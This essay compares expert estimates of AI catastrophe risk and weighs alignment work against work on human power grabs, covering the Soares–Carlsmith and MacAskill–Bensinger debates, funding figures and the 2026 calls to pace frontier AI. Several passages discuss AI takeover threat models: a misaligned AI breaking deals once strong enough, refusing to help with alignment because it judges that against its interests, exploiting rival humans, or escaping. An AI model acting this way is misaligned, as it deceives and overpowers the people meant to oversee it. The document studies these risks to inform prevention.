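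Soares expects alignment to be too hard to finish after one team builds a sufficiently capable system and before someone uses one. He compares hoping for success in that time to hoping that a new program will have no bugs, though he doesn't assume that alignment is harder than any problem engineers have solved. He also expects people under pressure to behave foolishly. He predicts that if a system produced plans to kill everyone, its developers would retrain it until the plans stopped appearing and then carry on.

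Carlsmith thought the head of a company who saw such plans would be far more alarmed than that. He expected researchers to have years of experience with systems capable enough to reveal the real problem, and to use those systems first in limited settings where they could still withdraw them. He also gave some weight to the possibility that alignment is fairly easy and that AI systems mostly do what people train them to do.

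The disagreement about the third step is largely about warning shots, meaning failures that do great harm without ending civilisation. Soares thinks there may never be a large one, because AI would quickly go from being too weak to cause a trillion dollars of damage to being able to kill everyone. He also doubts that people would learn from one. He argues that COVID-19 was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, yet governments still haven't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though only a few academics want such research and AI companies have far more money to resist a ban.

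Carlsmith found the virus example fairly compelling, but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that set back nuclear power for decades. He imagined an AI that killed 50 million people before governments stopped it by shutting down the internet, and expected research bans and even threats of war to follow. Soares conceded that such an event might change things, but thought it unlikely that an AI would have exactly the strength required.

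The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 supports Carlsmith on one point, since serious misbehaviour appeared while AI was still too weak to take over, and investigators could study it in detail. The attack caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, so it is a weak test of how governments would react to something worse. OpenAI's leaders had missed the significance of earlier signs, which is closer to what Soares would have predicted.

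### The danger of multiplying steps

Soares also objected to Carlsmith's method, arguing that a careful person who is unsure about a step tends to give it about 50 per cent. Six such steps multiply to 1.6 per cent and three to 12.5 per cent, whatever the subject. Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5 per cent, which lies between the two, mostly reflected this habit. He admitted that the method had affected him too, because his own answers to the six-step version came to 69 per cent instead of 77.

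His remedy was to break survival into steps as well. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community, and these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, its chance of survival is only 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, for example if a mediocre research community faced an easy problem. He also argued that some claims do require several things to be true, and that the case for catastrophe needs at least about three steps, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail.

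Soares is right that the choice of steps can push an estimate down. Carlsmith got about 5 per cent with both six steps and three, but he deliberately made the two versions consistent, so their agreement is little evidence against this. Still, most of the gap between 5 and 77 per cent comes from beliefs about engineers and governments that rearranging the steps would not change.

### Whether work on weaker systems carries over

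In response to the one-attempt argument, MacAskill says people wouldn't have to align a superintelligence unaided. They would first align or control systems somewhat weaker than human-level AI, then use those systems to help with the next generation, and repeat the process with each more capable generation. He asks how anyone can be so confident that all this work will fall short, especially if developers also gain time by restricting what the systems can do or by making deals with misaligned ones.

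Bensinger expects almost no progress from AI helpers in a race. He thinks an AI asked to solve alignment would be as baffled as the humans, get nowhere, be confidently wrong, or understand that helping was against its interests. He also thinks a system too simple to notice that its aims differ from ours is probably too simple to do the work. This leaves out a system that is both capable and reasonably well aligned, which is what MacAskill is counting on. Whether training can produce such a system is what they disagreed about in the first place.

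MacAskill and Bensinger also disagree about whether a misaligned AI would keep a deal with humans. MacAskill suggested that a risk-averse AI might keep a bargain instead of gambling on a takeover. Bensinger answered that leaving humans in charge is also risky for the AI, since they might build a bolder rival that threatens it. He doesn't expect an AI to keep a promise once it is strong enough to break it safely.

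Collier thinks the whole argument depends on a sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman ability, an assumption she says Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend in the book. If progress is continuous, she argues, people get more than one attempt. She adds that MIRI reached the same conclusions in the 2000s, when Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AI by hand, and has not changed its story now that AI is trained on human writing. Yudkowsky denies that his case requires a fast jump, and Bensinger compares slower progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

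Collier is probably right that near-certainty is hard to defend without assuming a jump. The example of the general shows that a gradual approach can end in a sudden change of incentives. But developers can inspect an AI system and run copies of it in staged situations, which nobody can do to a general, and even a large probability that these methods fail is not near-certainty.

### Whether small improvements could ever be enough

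A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asked how small measures would add up to decades of delay, or to an AI that doesn't kill everyone. He also asked why MacAskill's many measures couldn't include proposing a plan that would work. Another commenter doubted that easy wins would bring the risk below 50 per cent, let alone to a comfortable 0.1.

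Suppose that ten measures each remove a tenth of the remaining risk. Together they would cut a 95 per cent risk to 33 per cent, and a 20 per cent risk to 7 per cent. Both are large improvements, but few people would board an aircraft with a 7 per cent chance of crashing, and cutting the risk from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent would take about 50 such measures. But if alignment works only when every part of it works, as MIRI's staff tend to think, the first several measures might achieve almost nothing.

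This reply is strong because it doesn't depend on doom being nearly certain. Bensinger points out that people would get their families off a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, and 10 per cent is within MacAskill's own range. MacAskill answers that one could logically believe in a 10 per cent risk that only a global halt can reduce, but says he knows nobody who does. That may be true of the people he had in mind, but it doesn't explain why a risk of that size would be tolerable once no easy ways to reduce it remain.

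MacAskill also thinks a worldwide ban is extremely unlikely, and that a badly designed one could let slower companies catch up with the leaders, so more companies would be racing if development resumed. He once tried to persuade someone who could have doubled all charitable funding for AI safety, but failed because this person equated AI safety with stopping AI, which they thought was a stupid idea. Bensinger objects that calling a proposal hopeless helps to make it so. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander observes that both camps say what they honestly believe, and that each also thinks its own message is better public relations. MacAskill's example of one potential donor isn't enough to settle which camp is right.

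### How much policy the two sides share

Bensinger came to think that he and MacAskill agreed on most of what matters for policy, including that a slowdown would be valuable in principle, that the AI companies are irresponsible, and that computing power should be extensively monitored. He cared much more about these points than about whether the risk was 20 to 50 per cent, or higher. Shlegeris granted that such weaker claims matter most for decisions. But he said that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to build their book around a stronger claim, which they failed to justify, and that reviewers were entitled to respond to it.

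MacAskill's reply largely supports Bensinger. He wrote that the option to slow AI down in future would be extremely valuable, denied that he opposed government monitoring of computing power, and admitted that he had worded his criticism of the book's policy poorly. A government could therefore start tracking AI chips with the approval of both sides, which would prepare for the ban MIRI wants now and a slowdown MacAskill might want later.

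They still disagree about what to do now. MacAskill goes back and forth on whether AI progress should be faster or slower, but when he wrote he leaned towards thinking that slightly faster was mildly good. He reasoned that if the intelligence explosion began sooner, a shortage of computing power would slow it more, and society would recognise the danger earlier. He thinks how people govern the explosion matters much more than when it happens. One reader replied that nobody is governing it. MIRI's staff believe humanity will fail to prevent an AI takeover, so they think deliberately speeding up would bring that failure sooner.

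The worry about concentrated power also applies less directly to a ban than to a single government project, because a ban that held would stop anyone from using superintelligence to seize power. The danger lies in the enforcement, since inspectors would need sweeping powers, anyone who cheated successfully would have no rivals, and somebody would have to decide when the ban could end. Critics in the online discussion of MIRI's agreement complained that it has no exit plan.

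MacAskill wrote that he probably wouldn't continue the exchange, and he and MIRI don't appear to have resumed it in 2026. Some other people who reject near-certain doom are now closer to MIRI on policy, though. By September 2026 Christiano was calling for coordination and Amodei for a more measured pace, and neither had to accept Soares's figure of 77 per cent to do so.

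## How the estimates compare and what mix of work they support

Only three of the seven cases include enough figures to calculate AI takeover's share of the risk. That share is about half for the 2021 survey and for Christiano, and 60 to 70 per cent for Greenblatt.

| Case | Outcome counted | Takeover's share | Largest other risk | Work favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues' survey, 2021 | An existential catastrophe due to AI, assumed to have happened | 50% (median) | War and misuse, with medians of 10 to 12.5% each | The survey didn't ask |
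| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversible damage to humanity's future within ten years of powerful AI | 48% | Failures without mass death, such as a permanent dystopia | Alignment research; by 2026 also national and international coordination |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Takeover, authoritarian rule and harmful power grabs | 60 to 70% | Authoritarian rule and power grabs | Safety work inside AI companies |
| Davidson and Hadshar, for Forethought and 80,000 Hours, 2025 | A US coup within thirty years (Davidson); extreme power concentration (Hadshar) | No figure | Power grabs and slower concentration of power | Audits, transparency and shared access to the best AI |
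| MacAskill, 2025 | AI takeover | No figure | Coups and concentrated power | Many technical and governance measures together |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Five kinds of danger, without probabilities | No figure | Seizure of power by people | Safer training, monitoring, transparency laws and limits on chip exports |
| Barak, July 2026 | A very bad outcome for the US or humanity within about a decade | No figure | A "hot mess" with no single cause | Technical safety, stronger defences and better oversight |

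The three percentages are not directly comparable. The survey's figure is conditional on a catastrophe having happened, whereas Christiano's and Greenblatt's come from estimates of the total risk. Greenblatt also left out futures in which humans stay in control but waste most of their potential. If he had counted all of those as catastrophes, his total would approach 100 percentage points, and takeover's 35 would be little more than a third of it.

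The other four cases don't give enough information to calculate each risk's share of the total. Davidson's figure of about 10 per cent covers coups in only one country. MacAskill puts takeover between 1 and 10 per cent and says other challenges are on the same scale, but he gives no total, so takeover could be half of his risk or a tenth. Amodei and Barak give no probabilities.

The researchers' recommendations differ less than their estimates. Almost every row includes technical safety work, even where the researcher expects something other than takeover to go wrong.

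### Share of the risk and share of the effort

A person deciding what to work on needs to know how much risk their own work would remove. That depends on how hard the problem is to influence, whether other people have already taken the easiest opportunities, and what the person is good at. A constitutional lawyer might achieve far more by working on rules for military AI than by doing alignment research, even if she considers takeover the greater danger. For similar reasons, someone who thinks half of the risk is takeover needn't conclude that half of all money and staff should go to preventing it.

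80,000 Hours ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but tells most people only to keep it in mind, because few jobs in the field exist yet. It tells people who are well placed to help that the problem is "pretty likely to be your best option". Keeping the danger in mind can be useful too, since someone writing a safety policy for an AI company might otherwise unintentionally give a few executives too much control.

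The value of a particular measure also depends on how a person divides the risk. Take again the moderate who gives 20 points to AI takeover and 16 to human power grabs, and the pessimist who gives them 95 and 1. All the effects in this table are invented, and each is a percentage of the existing risk, so a 2 per cent cut in a 20-point risk saves 0.4 points:

| Measure and invented effect | Moderate | Pessimist |
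|---|---|---|
| Alignment research cuts takeover by 2% | Saves 0.4 points | Saves 1.9 points |
| Audits for hidden loyalties cut both risks by 1% | Saves 0.36 points | Saves 0.96 points |
| Centralising development cuts takeover by 10% and raises power grabs by 20% | Costs 1.2 points | Saves 9.3 points |

The moderate and the pessimist could easily cooperate on the research and the audits, since both gain from each. The pessimist thinks the research is worth twice as much as the audits, while the moderate sees little difference. They would disagree about centralisation. By the pessimist's estimates, it cuts takeover risk by 9.5 points and adds only 0.2 points of risk from dictators, but by the moderate's, it cuts takeover risk by 2 points and adds 3.2 points of risk from dictators.

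However, the moderate's answer depends on how much centralisation raises the risk of power grabs. If it raised that risk by 10 per cent instead of 20, centralisation would lower the moderate's estimate of catastrophic risk by 0.4 points. To predict a moderate's view of a centralised project, one would therefore also need to know how dangerous they thought its leaders would be.

The sums also leave out the extra opportunities that preventing takeovers gives would-be dictators. Both people put the chance of a power grab at 20 per cent if AI doesn't take over, and centralisation would raise it to 24 per cent. With this included, centralisation raises the combined risk of takeover and power grabs by about 1.7 percentage points for the moderate and lowers it by about 7 for the pessimist. The combined risk would stay the same for someone who put takeover at about 34 per cent, which is inside the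 moderate range. Two moderates who agreed about everything except the probability of takeover could therefore disagree about whether to centralise.

### Measures that help against several risks

Information security is one real measure that resembles the audits in the table. A company that controls who can alter its models makes it harder for an executive to plant a secret loyalty in them and for a misaligned system to corrupt its successor. Better security also concentrates power somewhat by slowing the spread of AI to other companies, but 80,000 Hours expects it to reduce concentration overall.

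Transparency rules would require companies to disclose what their systems can do, how they use them and what behaviour they train into them. Outsiders could then notice if a company was cutting corners on safety or keeping its best AI for a few insiders. Protecting whistleblowers also helps, because a plot or a cover-up is harder to sustain when employees can safely report it. That protection may become less useful as AI replaces employees.

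Other measures reduce the damage instead of changing the AI. Barak wants companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and governments to detect new viruses early and stock better protective equipment. These measures would help against terrorists and natural pandemics, and presumably against a misaligned AI that tried to use a virus, but they would do little against a coup.

### Measures that trade one risk for another

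Choices about who may build and use the best AI are harder. Centralising development and restricting access could reduce racing and misuse, but they concentrate power. Open release spreads power but makes misuse harder to stop. A pause would give researchers more time for safety work, though strict enforcement could also concentrate power.

Governments already make some of these choices. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. US officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Such decisions can be reasonable and still leave the best AI with a small number of people.

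As a compromise, 80,000 Hours suggests that companies share their best systems widely whenever this is safe, and otherwise give access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. Terrorists would still be denied access, but no single group would have far better AI than the institutions meant to check that group. Someone would have to decide which systems are safe and which bodies to trust, however, and that role would carry considerable power.

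Barak would rather give the public access and watch for misuse. He gives the example of a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model. If the worst that can happen is a refusal, the officer may as well try, but detection could ruin the whole plan. This monitoring requires companies to keep records of what users ask, and Barak regards privacy as one of the strongest defences against totalitarian rule. He proposes letting only AI monitors read the records, with strict limits on what they may report and how long companies keep the data.

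Davidson thinks people exaggerate the conflict between preventing human power grabs and preventing AI takeover. In an online exchange, he argued that measures against power grabs don't typically make AI takeover more likely, and may make it less likely for several reasons. If the winner of the AI race could rule everyone else, each competitor has more reason to race. A misaligned AI could also exploit ambitious people by offering to help them against their rivals, a strategy he compares to that of the Spanish conquistadors. And someone plotting a power grab would have to do things that are dangerous in themselves, such as teaching an AI to deceive auditors or carrying out plans that no independent person had checked.

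The best reply to Davidson is that his examples are mostly measures against tampering and secrecy, which are the easy cases. Other ways to prevent concentrated power spread AI among more companies or countries. 80,000 Hours, for example, suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States. That would make it harder for one government to control all advanced AI, but it could also create more competitors and more places from which a model might escape. Davidson recognises this difficulty when he guesses that centralising AI in a single project would make human takeover more likely and AI takeover less likely. He advises people who worry about either to be wary of pushing their preferred answer. His argument is convincing for audits and security, but it doesn't settle how many developers there should be.

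### Where the money and people go

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working to prevent AI-enabled power concentration, even fewer of them full time. It knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. This was probably the programme described in *New $4 million grants program!*, a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Some of the institute's grants concern issues other than coups or permanent dictatorship. The institute says one pays for a system that would let data owners control their data and charge AI companies for each query, and another pays for a review of laws on mass surveillance.

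Work on takeover and biological risk has far more money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million for 2026 by the time of publication.

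Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in 2025 were nearly 90 times as large as the single public round for power concentration, and its biosecurity grants were 16 times as large. These ratios exaggerate the difference because they compare a funder's whole year with one programme, and because some spending on AI security also helps to prevent coups. But they leave out AI companies' own safety spending. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards and would move more than 100 others, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That is more people than 80,000 Hours had found working on power concentration anywhere a year earlier.

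Money for AI governance is harder to compare because funders define it so differently. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, has pledged 500 million dollars over five years, partly to keep AI from concentrating power in a few corporations, according to Digital Watch's *Humanity AI launches $500M initiative to build a people-centred future*. That averages 100 million a year. But Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists projects on civil rights, labour and climate, along with half a million dollars for the Council on Foreign Relations to work on AI policy. Few of these grants seem aimed at preventing an AI-enabled coup, though they may be good uses of the money.

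A rough calculation shows why staffing can matter more than a risk's share. If each doubling of the number of people in a field removes the same fraction of the risk, one more person's contribution is proportional to the size of the risk divided by the number of people already working on it. Using invented staffing numbers of 2,000 people on takeover and 40 on power grabs, the moderate who gives them 20 and 16 points would get 20/2,000 = 0.01 for takeover and 16/40 = 0.4 for power grabs, so an extra person would do 40 times as much good on power grabs. For the pessimist who gives them 95 and 1, an extra person would do only about twice as much good on takeover as on power grabs.

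This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that both problems respond equally well to extra people. If power grabs were 40 times harder to influence, the moderate would have no reason to prefer working on them, and 80,000 Hours admits that nobody yet knows how hard they are. A small field can also have too few good projects and experienced supervisors to use more money well.

Still, work on power concentration has so much less staff and funding than work on AI takeover that a moderate has a good case for giving it the next few million dollars, though most spending could stay with AI takeover. The new money could go first to audits and transparency, which also help against AI takeover. Most of the leaders in the February 2026 poll also wanted more resources for work on takeovers by humans.

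Biosecurity's budget doesn't match its share of existential risk either. In 2025, biosecurity received about 16 per cent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI and biosecurity together, while the 2021 survey's median share for all misuse was no more than 12.5 per cent. Defences against disease would be worth paying for even if no attack could threaten humanity's future, because they can save millions of people from terrorists and ordinary pandemics.

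### The 2026 calls to slow down

Much of the work moderates favour takes time, and in 2026 several of them decided there might not be enough time to do it. In late July, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune reported. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

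akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list of signatories on 28 July, when it had 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Amodei and Barak both signed, as did Joe Carlsmith, now at Anthropic, and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, the lead author of its 2025 safety paper. The total soon reached 1,224, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He pointed out that the signatories wanted preparations for a future slowdown and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* likewise reported that they called for neither a stop nor a pause.

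Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the problem behind their request to the prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might be safer if everyone slowed down, and all might prefer it, but each has reason to continue because a company that slows down alone loses its position to the others. An agreement can change this only if each company can check that the others are keeping to it, which is why the signatories wanted technical tools as well as political ones.

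In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had occurred. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

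Amodei had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because he didn't know what researchers would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people significantly or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 researchers could study those problems directly. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. Someone who doubts that alignment research works would find this less persuasive.

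Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators continuous access similar to that of employees, so they could check how models were trained as well as how the finished models behaved. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

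Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump, however, rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Chinese readers had some reason to think so, since Amodei wanted tighter limits on chip exports to keep China from overtaking the United States, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

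By the end of November Amodei wanted legislation. In January he had thought that laws requiring transparency were the right place to start, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now proposed a law for the leading companies based on five principles, which Diario TI describes in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents.
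- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei didn't propose specific levels.

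Anthropic also postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the delay. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own waiting period before a new model may help improve the next one is 14 days. If a company developed a new generation every 180 days and could do nothing useful during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by 8 per cent, and 60 to 90 days by a third to a half. The real effect would be smaller because staff could keep working with older models.

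Amodei's position has changed, but it still falls well short of what MIRI wants. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, it would bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. A refusal would mean that the disagreement is about the size of the danger, rather than about whether countries such as China would cooperate.

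Mowshowitz also doubts that the proposed tests and audits would have much effect, since an unwilling company could satisfy the rules with a risk report that reveals little. He says the embedded evaluators have not received the full access companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

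OpenAI's leaders responded within hours of Amodei's second essay by proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass humans, UA.News reports. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its first public share sale eleven days before the essay, and large companies can often handle new rules more easily than smaller rivals. But a company interested only in publicity might not have delayed its own model. Any law will have to go through Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, as Parekh notes.

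Amodei's September case for slowing down was mainly about losing control of AI, but some of his measures would also help against power grabs. Embedded evaluators might notice executives keeping a powerful system for themselves. A waiting period could stop one company from using each new model to pull further ahead, one of Hadshar's main fears. Other measures could increase the danger of a power grab. Chip controls are meant to preserve one group of countries' lead, and officials who can block a company's training could favour a rival they control. The moderate in the worked example would want to know who supervises those officials before supporting the law, while the pessimist would have much less reason to ask.
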